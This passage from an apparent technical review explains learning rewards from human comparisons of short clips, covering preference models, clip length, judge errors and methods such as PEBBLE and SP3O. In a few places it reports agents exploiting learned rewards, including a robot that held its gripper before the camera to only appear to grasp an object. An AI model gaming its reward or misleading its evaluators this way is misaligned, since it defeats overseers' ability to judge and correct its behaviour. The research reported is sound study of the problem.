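Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced one part at a time, using simulated answers throughout.

In one test, the simulated judge gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparing two clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robots, comparisons worked much better, even though these scores had none of the inconsistency of human ones. This is probably because the rewards vary a lot in size, which makes their totals hard to predict. On Atari, the program limited every reward to between −1 and 1, which removed most of that difficulty, and neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

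On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips gave much worse results for the same number of answers. A simulated judge can compare single frames as easily as clips, so the results must have been worse because one frame gives the reward model so little information.

Asking all the questions at the start caused a strange failure in Pong, where the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It repeated the same sequence of shots in an endless rally. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player misses most balls and wins few points, so the early clips probably gave the model a lot of data about missing and little about winning. Once the agent stopped missing, it reached situations that the answers didn't cover. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*,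 add that a reward model has to extrapolate in such situations and may predict too high a reward, which leads the agent to seek those situations out.

More answers at the start would not necessarily help. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The models had learned from as many as 6,800 answers, but in three games the new agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward soared while the real score collapsed. The answers had covered the earlier agents' behaviour, and the new agents behaved differently. When people keep answering questions throughout training, a loophole soon appears in the clips, and they can mark it down.

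### How long should a clip be?

Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. Christiano and colleagues found that a longer clip taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame. They chose the length based on how long people took to judge the clips. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, and they report that going below one or two seconds saved very little time. Above that, judging time grew roughly in line with length, and they aimed for the shortest clip at which this was true.

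If a viewer needs three seconds to work out what is happening in a clip of any length, cutting a one-second clip in half saves almost no time and discards half the evidence. The best length therefore depends on the task and the viewer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest letting people adjust it as they go.

Clip length also mattered in later tests with simulated judges, though these tests left out the time a person needs to understand a clip. Adikari and colleagues gave each judge 300 questions and tried clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps on a simulated runner. The shorter clips gave faster progress at first, but the 50-step clips overtook them. Length mattered more than choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty, which helped only modestly. But 300 pairs of 50-step clips contain 50 times as much behaviour as 300 pairs of single steps, so viewing time was not held equal. *Models of human preference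 for learning reward functions* (2022) tried lengths from 1 to 20 steps and found that longer segments helped a lot in some conditions and not at all in others.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, fixed the total amount of viewing instead. Their method adjusts the policy without a reward model, and they assume that people judge a clip by its reward plus a guess about what comes next. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good a policy is stays below

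(1 / (1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γᴸ⁻¹ ν.

Here L is the number of steps in a clip, N is the total number of steps watched, γ is the discount per step, and ν is the largest possible error in the person's guess. Longer clips increase the first term, because the same viewing time covers fewer of them, and shrink the second, because the guess concerns a more distant future, which counts for less. In tests on a simulated runner, the best clip length rose with the viewing budget, as the formula predicts.

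### What two seconds can show about a person's aims

Christiano and colleagues told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For Atari, they added that it did not matter how the agent had got into its situation or how many lives it had left. A contractor who followed these instructions would credit an agent for putting a plate in the dishwasher but, unlike a TAMER trainer, not for turning towards it.

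Comparing two-second clips can be enough to convey a long-term goal, because the agent learns for itself which steps lead to reward. In Breakout, a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. In a two-second clip, digging looks like hitting any other brick, but the judge does not need to recognise the plan. The agent can discover it from a reward for broken bricks.

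But some goals can't be judged from a single clip. Suppose the host wants the robot to clear plates in the order the guests finished. No two-second clip shows that order, and the reward model for Atari, which took only four frames as input at a time, could not have represented it. People can also misjudge what happens within a clip. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

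Much of what the contractors expressed was what the researchers wanted. In one task, where a robot arm had to keep its tip near a dot, the researchers instructed contractors to judge a clip in which the tip was near for a while and then far away as worse than one in which it stayed at a middling distance throughout. This is a rule for adding up what happens in a clip, and it is disputed whether people do this in the way the reward model assumes.

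The instruction to stay level with other cars in Enduro should hold at any time of day and in any weather. The agent followed it for much of the game but had trouble when the background changed, so it had probably learned something narrower. When Rahtz repeated the experiment, the game stopped before the weather could change. Rahtz also points out that the comparisons covered almost every position the car could take on the track, so the reward model may have memorised which positions people liked.

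## Whether people judge outcomes or decisions

Suppose a delivery van has to reach a destination on a grid of streets, and every move has a reward of −1. One clip shows the van driving two squares towards the destination, and another shows it driving two squares away. Both clips have a partial return of −2. The preference model that Christiano and colleagues used therefore predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, although few people would be indifferent between them.

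*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Stone and four co-authors, argues from cases like this that people judge the decisions in a clip and not just the rewards. It scores each clip by its regret instead. The van that drives away wastes two moves and needs two more to get back, so its regret is 4. The van that heads straight for the destination has a regret of 0. From these scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose the second van with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%.

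### Partial return and regret as formulas

The partial return of a clip with situations s₁ to sₖ and actions a₁ to aₖ is r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₖ, aₖ). Regret depends on what the best possible policy would achieve. Let V*(s) be the expected return from situation s under that policy, and Q*(s, a) the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows that policy. The optimal advantage is

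A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. (The advantage in COACH can be positive, because it compares an action with the agent's current habits.) In the example of the glass held above the tray, lowering it only halfway has an optimal advantage of 2 − 4 = −2. Regret is the sum of these advantages over the clip with the sign reversed:

regret = − [A*(s₁, a₁) + … + A*(sₖ, aₖ)],

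P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B))).

If every action has a certain result, the values of the situations in the middle of the clip cancel out, leaving

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)].

Regret therefore includes both the partial return and how much the agent's prospects changed. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another a car scraping the wall as it swerves out of danger. Only the second car is damaged during its clip, so it has the lower partial return. But the first car has the higher regret, because its clip ends just before a crash.

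The two formulas for regret give different numbers when chance plays a part. The sum of advantages is unaffected by luck, because Q* averages over everything that might follow an action. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, this sum still treats the purchase as a bad decision, while the formula with start and end values includes the win. That second formula, with its sign reversed, is called the change in expected return. It describes a judge who cares about results and prospects but not about whether the decision was wise.

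### What a perfect set of answers would reveal

Suppose a judge follows one of these preference models exactly and answers every possible question about clips of a given length, an unlimited number of times. The model is identifiable if these answers are always enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the judge's own. Knox, Stone and their co-authors proved that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial return model sometimes is not.

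One counterexample is a gamble. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble with equal chances of losing 10 or winning a prize. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, it is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should play safe.

| Clip | Partial return, prize of 11 | Partial return, prize of 9 | Regret, prize of 11 | Regret, prize of 9 |
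|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gambles and wins | 11 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Plays safe | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gambles and loses | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0.5 |

A judge who compares clips by partial return and makes no mistakes ranks them in the same order whether the prize is 9 or 11, so even unlimited answers can't show whether the agent should gamble. A judge who compares them by regret prefers both gambling clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, and prefers the safe clip when it is 9.

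The first judge's mistakes would be useful, because under the Bradley–Terry formula their frequency reveals the size of the gap. But the judge would mistakenly prefer playing safe to winning only about once in 60,000 comparisons with the larger prize and once in 8,000 with the smaller one. Nobody could collect enough answers to tell these rates apart.

The problem can also arise without chance. Suppose a robot can end its job in one step with a reward of −3, or take a longer route of two steps. The longer route is better if each of its steps has a reward of −1, and worse if each has a reward of −2. If every clip lasts one step, a judge who goes by partial return prefers a step along the longer route in both cases. Similar examples exist for any fixed clip length.

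Tasks that can end early have a further problem that the judge's mistakes don't remove. Comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the zero point of the reward, which is why the table-clearing robot could end up wiping forever. If each of the van's moves had a reward of 1 instead of −1, a judge who goes by partial return would give the same answers, but the van's best policy would be never to arrive. Regret would change, because driving away from the destination would no longer be a waste.

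A partial remedy is to pad clips that end early with empty steps that have zero reward. If the van arrives after one move, the clip then contains one real move and two empty ones, so changing the penalty for each move affects how the clip compares with one containing three real moves. Many designers avoid the problem by giving every task a fixed length.

The proof for regret starts from the fact that a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is a best action. A judge who goes by regret ranks these clips highest, so any reward function that reproduces the judge's ordering must make the same actions best. The proof is a good reason to want judges who go by regret, but it doesn't show that people judge this way.

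### Fifty people and a delivery van

The same researchers built a delivery game on a 10×10 grid to find out which formula describes people better. The game ended when the van reached its destination, for a reward of +50, or hit a sheep, for −50. Each move gave −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. Some squares held a coin (+1), which stayed in place after the van passed, or a roadblock (−1). The researchers wanted bad driving to be easy to spot but the best route to be hard to work out from most squares, as in many real tasks.

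The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and described the rewards to them as amounts of money. Participants practised on maps that each taught one or two ideas, drove the van on the real map, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers discarded data from anyone who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Since the participants had learned the rewards, the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and see which matched the participants' preferences.

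Regret fits people's answers better than partial return, but neither formula is good at predicting a single answer. A coin flip has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 per answer, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. This means that partial return typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 54%, and regret about 57%.

Another result suggests more directly that partial return leaves something out. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. But this doesn't establish that they were judging decisions. Nothing in the game happens by chance, so regret is just the change in expected return with the sign reversed, and someone who looked only at where the van ended up would choose the same clips as someone who asked whether each turn was wise.

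The researchers then learned reward functions from the answers. This is harder with regret, because every adjustment to the reward changes the best policy, and with it V* and Q*. They dealt with this by choosing a set of policies in advance and calculating how many coins, bricks and other features each policy would encounter from every square. For any new set of rewards, the value of each policy is then a weighted sum of these counts, and the highest value approximates V*. This works on a small grid with a few features, but would be hard to do for a robot with a camera.

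The researchers split the answers into groups of different sizes and trained a policy on each group. With about 180 answers or more, both preference models always led to near-optimal driving, meaning at least 90% of the way from random driving to the best possible. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, although at 18 the difference could have been due to chance. The partial return model also relied on a second batch of comparisons, in which one clip ended early, collected solely to fix the zero point of its reward. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random driving.

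In a further test on 100 randomly generated grids, simulated judges answered using one of the two formulas, and the program learned using the same one. The regret formula led to near-optimal policies on more grids than the other formula did, at every number of answers tested.

### When a learned advantage stands in for a reward

If people judge by something like regret, it is puzzling that systems built on partial return work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023). Both preference models add up some function g(s, a) over the steps of a clip and compare the totals. The g that fits people's answers is the reward if they judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage if they judge by regret. The calculation is the same either way, so a designer may well have learned an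 advantage and called it a reward.

If the advantage is learned perfectly, the mistake doesn't harm the final policy. In every situation the best action has an advantage of zero and all others are negative, so an agent gets the highest possible total, zero, by always taking a best action. The discount doesn't change this, since there is never anything to gain later. The robot holding the glass would also learn quickly, because it would be penalized as soon as it dropped the glass, not when the glass turned out to be broken.

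This may be why Christiano and colleagues found that learned rewards could work better than the hidden ones. Knox and colleagues saw the same effect on 100 small grids, where a standard algorithm needed less experience to learn from an estimated advantage than from the true reward. But an agent that knows the advantage of every action doesn't need reinforcement learning, because it can take the action with the highest advantage.

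A learned advantage always contains errors, and errors in the zero point are again the main problem. If the estimates are slightly too high, an agent may find a loop, a path that ends where it began, with a total above zero, and collect reward for ever by repeating it. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task as soon as it can. Knox and colleagues compared agents that used the learned advantage as a reward with agents that just took the highest-scoring action. Their scores differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those. Padding clips that ended early brought the best action's score closer to zero, but not all the way.

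Like TAMER's predictions of approval, a learned advantage goes out of date when circumstances change, for example when someone moves the dishwasher. The designer hoped to learn an abstract preference about outcomes but got a long list of specific preferences about actions. For single text replies, where nothing follows the reply, the two preference models lead to the same training procedure.

### Contrastive preference learning

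In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) accept that people's answers are about advantages and use them to train the policy directly, without first learning a reward or an advantage.

Their derivation starts from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. It maximises the expected discounted sum of

r(s, a) − α log π(a|s),

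where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for this objective takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a) / α):

π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s, a) / α) / Σ exp(Q*(s, b) / α),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The value of the situation is a softened maximum over the same actions,

V*(s) = α log Σ exp(Q*(s, b) / α),

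so the denominator equals exp(V*(s) / α). This gives

π*(a|s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / α) = exp(A*(s, a) / α),

and after taking logarithms,

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s).

The log-probability of an action under the best policy is therefore its advantage, apart from the factor α. Hejna and colleagues put α log π in place of the advantage in the regret preference model. With γ as the discount, the score of a clip becomes

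S = α [log π(a₁|s₁) + γ log π(a₂|s₂) + γ² log π(a₃|s₃) + …],

and the loss is the usual one for comparisons:

loss = − Σ log [exp S(preferred) / (exp S(preferred) + exp S(other))].

In an example with two-step clips, α = 1 and no discount, the policy gives the actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and those in the other clip 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.30 and 0.06, so the predicted odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the preferred clip. Training increases these odds by making the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other.

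The method also fixes the zero point of the advantages, because adding a constant to every advantage would multiply every probability by the same factor, and the probabilities would no longer sum to 1. The resulting policy is therefore the best policy for some reward function. Hejna and colleagues proved that, with unlimited answers from judges who follow the regret model, it is the best policy for the judges' reward function.

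Many policies fit a limited number of answers equally well, and some of them give high probabilities to actions that no clip contains. An agent that takes such actions soon reaches situations the data doesn't cover. In their main experiments, Hejna and colleagues started with a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour, then adjusted it to fit the preferences. The policy worked from camera images on tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. Their method matched earlier ones that use reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter as many parameters. When the data contained more comparisons per clip, it did better on five of six tasks.

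These results show that the shortcut works as an algorithm, but they don't test whether people judge by regret. The shortcut also prevents the agent from discovering good strategies that the judges don't know. In Breakout, for example, an agent that learns only from the advantages in people's answers won't dig a tunnel unless the judges already recognise digging as a good move.

### Teaching people to answer as the formula assumes

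A designer can try to change how people answer instead of changing the formula to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised April 2026). All participants learned the rewards beforehand, so the aim was to change how they turned these rewards into answers, not what they wanted.

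In the first experiment, one group saw the partial return of each clip, another saw the regret, and a control group saw neither. Each group had about 40 people, and nobody told participants to use the numbers. Showing these numbers would be pointless outside an experiment, because a designer who could calculate them would already have the reward.

In the second experiment, each group of ten people learned to calculate one of the two quantities. The partial return group calculated the "score so far", and the regret group calculated the "biggest possible final score", which gives the same ranking as regret when both clips start from the same square. Both groups practised with feedback, then answered an on-screen question about which path had the higher score of the kind they had studied.

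The third experiment changed only the question and had nine people per group. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows the share of answers that match each formula when applied with no allowance for mistakes. The second row of training results comes from a follow-up in which people trained on the delivery game, then judged clips of a spaceship game with different rewards.

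| Change | Partial return: control group | Partial return: changed group | Regret: control group | Regret: changed group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Numbers on the screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question only | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, regret matched more answers than partial return did. People also seemed to find regret more natural. Those who had trained in the same game rated their agreement with the regret rule at 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and with the partial return rule at 4.2.

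People were easier to move towards partial return than towards regret, partly because they started further from it. Rewording the question raised the match with partial return by ten percentage points but had no measurable effect on the match with regret. Christiano and colleagues had in effect already used this method when they told contractors to decide only on what they saw in the clip. Their contractors may therefore have followed partial return more closely than people without that instruction.

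Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired people out. The regret group reported more trouble focusing than the partial return group, but its average was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 means "very difficult". Its members were also less confident that they could work out the quantity (4.6 against 6.0), which seems a likelier cause. The control group already matched regret 73% of the time, so there was also less room to improve.

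Closer agreement with a formula did not always produce a better agent. When people were trained in partial return on the same game, their answers matched the formula far more often, but the rewards learned from those answers led to good driving less often than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problem. In the spaceship game, training people in regret did not bring their answers closer to the formula, but the learned rewards improved. Each group had only ten people, so some of these differences are probably noise. The comprehension and attention checks removed 19 of 49 people in the same-game training experiment and 33 of 60 in the experiment on wording, so the results describe the more careful participants.

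Another experiment added chance to the game, which makes it possible to separate decisions from prospects. A van that entered a tunnel came out of one chosen at random. Entering a tunnel was a good bet far from the destination and a bad one close to it. One group saw the question about decision-making, and another saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to direct attention to results and prospects. Neither question moved answers significantly towards its intended formula. The second instead moved them significantly towards regret. People clearly look beyond the rewards in a clip, but these experiments leave open whether they judge the quality of the decisions or where the agent ended up.

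### Judges who do not know the best move

Modelling preferences by regret means assuming that judges can recognise good play. Knox, Stone and their co-authors acknowledged this in 2022, and compared it to the common assumption in imitation learning that people can give good demonstrations. They expected the regret assumption to hold less well where people have less expertise. The assumption is awkward for reinforcement learning from human feedback, whose appeal is that people can judge what they can't do themselves.

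The delivery game partly answers this objection. Participants could not easily work out the best route from most squares, yet regret still predicted their choices better than partial return. A judge who is unsure of the best route may still notice when the van turns back on itself. If such a judge's errors are random, the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for them as noise, but a judge with a false belief will make the same error every time. The participants were also trained and judged routes on a 10×10 grid, which is very different from watching an unfamiliar robot.

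*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a judge's false belief can lead a program to learn the wrong goal. A robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows it taking a single step to the left edge, and the other shows it taking two steps in the opposite direction. Suppose the judge believes that the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. The judge will prefer the step to the left. If the left edge is really a dead end and the program knows this, the regret model can explain that preference only by assigning a high value to the left edge itself, even though the judge wanted the robot to reach the treasure.

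Their alternative is to score a clip by its bootstrapped return,

r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₖ, aₖ) + V(end),

where V is whatever the judge expects to follow, right or wrong. The program fits r and V to the answers together. In the example, the judge's mistake ends up as a high V at the left edge, and r remains correct. The two can be told apart because V counts only where a clip ends, while a reward counts whenever the robot collects it. Similarly, a chess player may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. The player's only goal is to win, so the value of the captured queen belongs in V and not in r.

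Marklund and Van Roy proved that this separation works under two conditions. Some reward function must describe what the person wants over the long run, and the person must compare clips by imagining how each would continue, based on fixed beliefs about the world and the agent's behaviour. Under those beliefs, the starting situation must have no lasting effect on how often the agent visits each situation. If r and V then fit all the person's preferences between clips, r is the right one. The person's beliefs can be wrong but must not change, whereas someone who watches the robot bump into the left edge would presumably stop believing that the grid wraps round.

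The method also recovers the right reward if people judge by partial return, since V can then be the same everywhere. But a program that assumes partial return or regret can learn the wrong reward from people who look ahead in this way. The method's drawback is that it must learn a second function from the same answers.

Assmus and colleagues also object to regret because people may not know the best policy. In SP3O, they assume that the judge can roughly predict how the agent in the clip will continue under its current policy. Someone who has watched a clumsy robot for a while may be able to do that without knowing how a skilled robot would behave. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) makes a related criticism, that existing methods often treat clips as if an optimal policy had produced them. It keeps regret but accounts for the policy the agent was following.

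| Preference model | Score of a clip | What the judge has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Rewards in the clip | What happened |
| Change in expected return | Rewards, plus the change in value under the best policy | How well the best policy would do from the start and from the end |
| Regret | Sum of the optimal advantages | How good each action was compared with the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | Rewards, plus the judge's own estimate of what follows | Nothing beyond the clip, since the estimate may be wrong |
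| SP3O | Rewards, plus a rough estimate of what this agent will earn next | Roughly how this agent will carry on |

### SP3O: many answers and no reward model

Like contrastive preference learning, SP3O trains the policy without a reward model, but the agent keeps producing new behaviour for people to judge. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current policy runs several times, and the program cuts the runs into clips of equal length and pairs them at random. The clips in a pair need not start in the same situation.
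2. Several judges compare each pair. The program turns the share p who chose the first clip into an estimated gap in score, D = log(p / (1 − p)). If 44 of 50 judges choose the first clip, D is about 2.
3. The program makes the actions in the better clip more likely and those in the worse clip less likely, in proportion to D. It limits how far the probabilities can move, because the clips came from the old policy and say little about a very different one.
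4. After a few such adjustments, the new policy produces the next set of clips.

Assmus and colleagues proved that, at the start of each round, clips push the policy in the same direction on average as whole trajectories would. The proof assumes that judges estimate the agent's future correctly.

The researchers compared SP3O with three other methods that have no reward model, Online DPO, P3O and ZPG, all of which compare whole trajectories. They tested the methods on a simulated four-legged walker, two-legged runner and swimmer. In each round, the judge saw as many steps with SP3O as with Online DPO and P3O, but only a little over half as many with ZPG. As the tasks became longer, SP3O's performance held steady or improved on all three robots, while each of the other methods got worse on at least one. On the longest tasks, SP3O performed best on every robot with at least one of the three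 clip lengths tested. The best length varied, so a user who had to choose one in advance might get worse results.

The simulated judges also had more information than a person would. They estimated what would follow a clip from the rewards the agent went on to earn in that run. A person can't see these rewards and would have to guess from a few seconds of movement. The comparison did not include contrastive preference learning or a method with a reward model, so it doesn't show which approach makes the best use of a given number of answers.

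SP3O needs a very large number of answers. With only one judge per pair, p is either 0 or 1 and the estimated gap is infinite, so the robot experiments used 50 simulated answers for each pair. (In a test on language models, the researchers set D to 1 or −1 instead.) For a 1,000-step task with 50-step clips, each round compared 900 pairs, which comes to 4.5 million answers over the 100 rounds of training. Christiano and colleagues had trained their simulated robots with 700 answers from people. Assmus and colleagues accept that needing so many answers restricts SP3O to cases where feedback is easy to get, and they suggest using rules or AI models as judges.

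## Simulated judges, real judges and the number of questions

Simulated judges gave all of the millions of answers that trained SP3O's robots. Zhu, Meger and Dudek note in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) that most robotics research on preferences also relies on simulated judges, because people are expensive, and brings in people only for a few demonstrations, such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of papers from 2012 to 2024 that found researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone other than themselves.

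### Why a program answers the questions

A typical learning curve averages ten runs. If each run needs 1,400 answers at three to five seconds each, a person has to spend 12 to 19 hours answering to produce one curve. Researchers also can't see a person's reward function, so they can't calculate how well an agent has satisfied it. With a simulated judge, they know the reward function and use it both to generate the answers and to score the final agent.

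This assumes that people judge clips by partial return, notice every difference, never press the wrong key, and want exactly what the written reward describes. The delivery game already gave reason to doubt that people judge by partial return. Perfect consistency can also be a drawback, because a judge that never errs reveals only which clip is better, not by how much. Zhu and colleagues cite arguments that this lack of noise can make it harder to learn people's true preferences.

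### PEBBLE: explore first, then ask, then relabel

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, wanted to reduce the number of questions without asking people for anything more than comparisons. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent explores before anyone answers a question. It earns a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen.
2. A person or a simulated judge compares pairs of clips, and the program fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to the answers. By default it asks about the pairs for which the model's prediction is closest to 50–50.
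3. The program recalculates the reward of every step the agent has ever taken, using the new reward model.
4. The agent practises, adds the new steps to its store of experience, and learns from the whole store. After a while the program returns to step 2.

Exploring first helps because an untrained robot just twitches, and a person can't say much about two clips of twitching. The exploration reward for a situation s is

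r(s) = log ‖s − s′‖,

where s′ is the k-th closest situation in the store. A table-clearing robot would earn little for holding its arm where it has held it many times, and more for reaching across the table. After 10,000 steps of this, the first clips already show a variety of movements.

The store matters because practice takes a lot of time. The policy-gradient algorithms that Christiano and colleagues chose learn from the current policy's experience and then discard it. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which can keep learning from older policies' experience. But the reward model changes after every round of questions, so the stored rewards go out of date. Suppose the first reward model gives 0.3 for any movement towards a glass, and a later one gives −0.8 if the movement is fast. Without relabelling, the store would contain both rewards for the same fast movement, and the agent would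 learn from both.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their version of the 2017 method that uses a newer policy-gradient algorithm. A simulated judge answered 400, 700 or 1,400 questions for PEBBLE and 1,400 or 2,100 for Preference PPO. On three simulated robots that had to run or walk, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers did as well as SAC trained on the hidden reward. Preference PPO didn't match PPO trained on the hidden reward, even with 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also did better than Preference PPO on six robot-arm tasks.

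Other methods could get some of PEBBLE's gain, since exploring first also improved Preference PPO on two of the three robots. On the four-legged robot, relabelling greatly improved PEBBLE, and exploration improved it further.

The researchers also answered questions about one-second clips themselves, spending at most an hour on each task. They used 50 answers to teach the one-legged robot a backflip, for which Christiano and colleagues had used 900, and 200 answers to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. The evidence for these skills is again a set of videos, and the people who answered the questions had designed the algorithm.

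### B-Pref: judges with faults

If a method works only with a perfect judge, its label count says little about how many answers it would need from people. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore built a benchmark around judges with known faults. The general form weights the rewards in a clip of k steps by how recent they are,

R(A) = γᵏ⁻¹ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γ r(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁) + r(sₖ, aₖ),

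and then chooses with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β (R(B) − R(A)))).

At β = 0 the judge picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows it approaches perfect consistency. Each judge in the benchmark has only one fault, so that researchers can measure the effect of each fault separately.

| Judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always chooses the higher partial return |
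| Random | Follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities with β = 1, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Answers perfectly, then flips one answer in ten |
| Short-sighted | Uses γ = 0.9, so recent steps count for more |
| Skipping | Refuses to compare two clips if both have a low partial return |
| Tying | Answers "equally good" if the partial returns are close |

For the short-sighted judge, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step carries less than 1% as much as the last. The tying judge's threshold for a tie rises as the agent improves. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a method for coping with wrong answers, reuses this judge and sets the threshold at a tenth of the current policy's average total reward per clip. If that average is 20, the judge calls any gap below 2 a tie.

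The judges' faults changed the scores more than the ranking. PEBBLE stayed ahead of Preference PPO on most of the four tasks, even though both methods now explored first and chose their questions in the same way. Both did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying judges, and both often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. The random judge errs exactly as the reward model's formula assumes, but its errors still remove information that the formula can't replace.

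On the four-legged robot, the skipping and tying judges were more useful than the perfect one. A perfect judge has to name a winner even when two clips differ only slightly, and its answer looks the same as one about a huge difference. An answer of "equally good" at least indicates that the totals are close, which is a good reason to give people that option. The timing of the questions mattered less. Asking more of them early on, as Christiano and colleagues had done, brought no large gain on most tasks.

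Later results suggest that the trouble with wrong answers is serious. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to press a button. With one answer in ten flipped, an existing preference method called MRN succeeded 16% of the time, and with 15% flipped it succeeded 2% of the time. An agent trained on the hidden reward succeeded every time. Cao and colleagues propose starting from a rough reward r₀ that someone has written beforehand and using the answers only to learn a correction r′:

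r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a)).

With a simple r₀ based on distances, success rose to 99% when 10% of the answers were flipped and to 46% when 15% were. Bad answers can't corrupt r₀, but someone has to write it.

A simulated judge that flips answers at random is as likely to prefer a dropped tray to a safe delivery as to misjudge two nearly identical clips. People presumably make more of their mistakes on close pairs, although an overall rate of one flip in ten seems realistic given how often Ibarz and colleagues' contractors made mistakes. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) simulated a judge that is inconsistent only when two clips have similar returns, and existing methods still got substantially worse. Its own method trains several agents at once and rewards them for behaving differently, which gives the judge clips that are easier to tell apart.

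All of B-Pref's simulated judges base their answers on the written reward. They may report it wrongly, leave out part of it or give no answer, but none of them applies a different goal.

### Moments that count for more, and answers from a crowd

Apart from the short-sighted judge, these programs give every step of a clip the same weight. Kim, Park and colleagues drop that assumption in *Preference Transformer* (2023). They score a clip by a weighted sum,

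R(A) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where each reward r can depend on everything that has happened in the clip so far. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, produces the rewards and weights. One part of it looks only backwards from each step, and another looks at the clip in both directions.

Suppose the table-clearing robot carries a glass smoothly for 19 steps, earning 0.1 each time, and then drops it for −1. Its unweighted total is 0.9, which is higher than the 0 earned by a robot that stands still, although most hosts would prefer the robot that stood still. A weight of 5 on the drop changes the total to 1.9 − 5 = −3.1. An ordinary reward model could get the same result by penalising drops more heavily, so the weights are most useful when the same event matters more in some clips than in others. For example, a slight wobble might decide the choice between two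 uneventful clips, but it wouldn't matter if a glass broke in one of them. If a reward can depend on earlier steps, it can also express an order, such as glasses before plates.

The Preference Transformer used real human answers to learn several control tasks on which earlier methods failed, and it gave more weight to critical events. This makes it a useful model of people's answers, but it is weaker evidence that people themselves give those events more weight, because a more flexible network may fit human answers better for other reasons.

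Testing such ideas requires human answers that different research groups can share. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) provides large sets of answers from crowd workers, a labelling platform that handles several types of feedback, and standard algorithms for comparison. The algorithms work offline, learning from recorded behaviour without further practice, so many researchers can reuse answers that someone has paid for once. However, the crowd workers can't mark down any loophole the new agent finds, although offline algorithms reduce that danger by keeping the agent close to the recorded behaviour.

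### Ten answers from people and ten from a program

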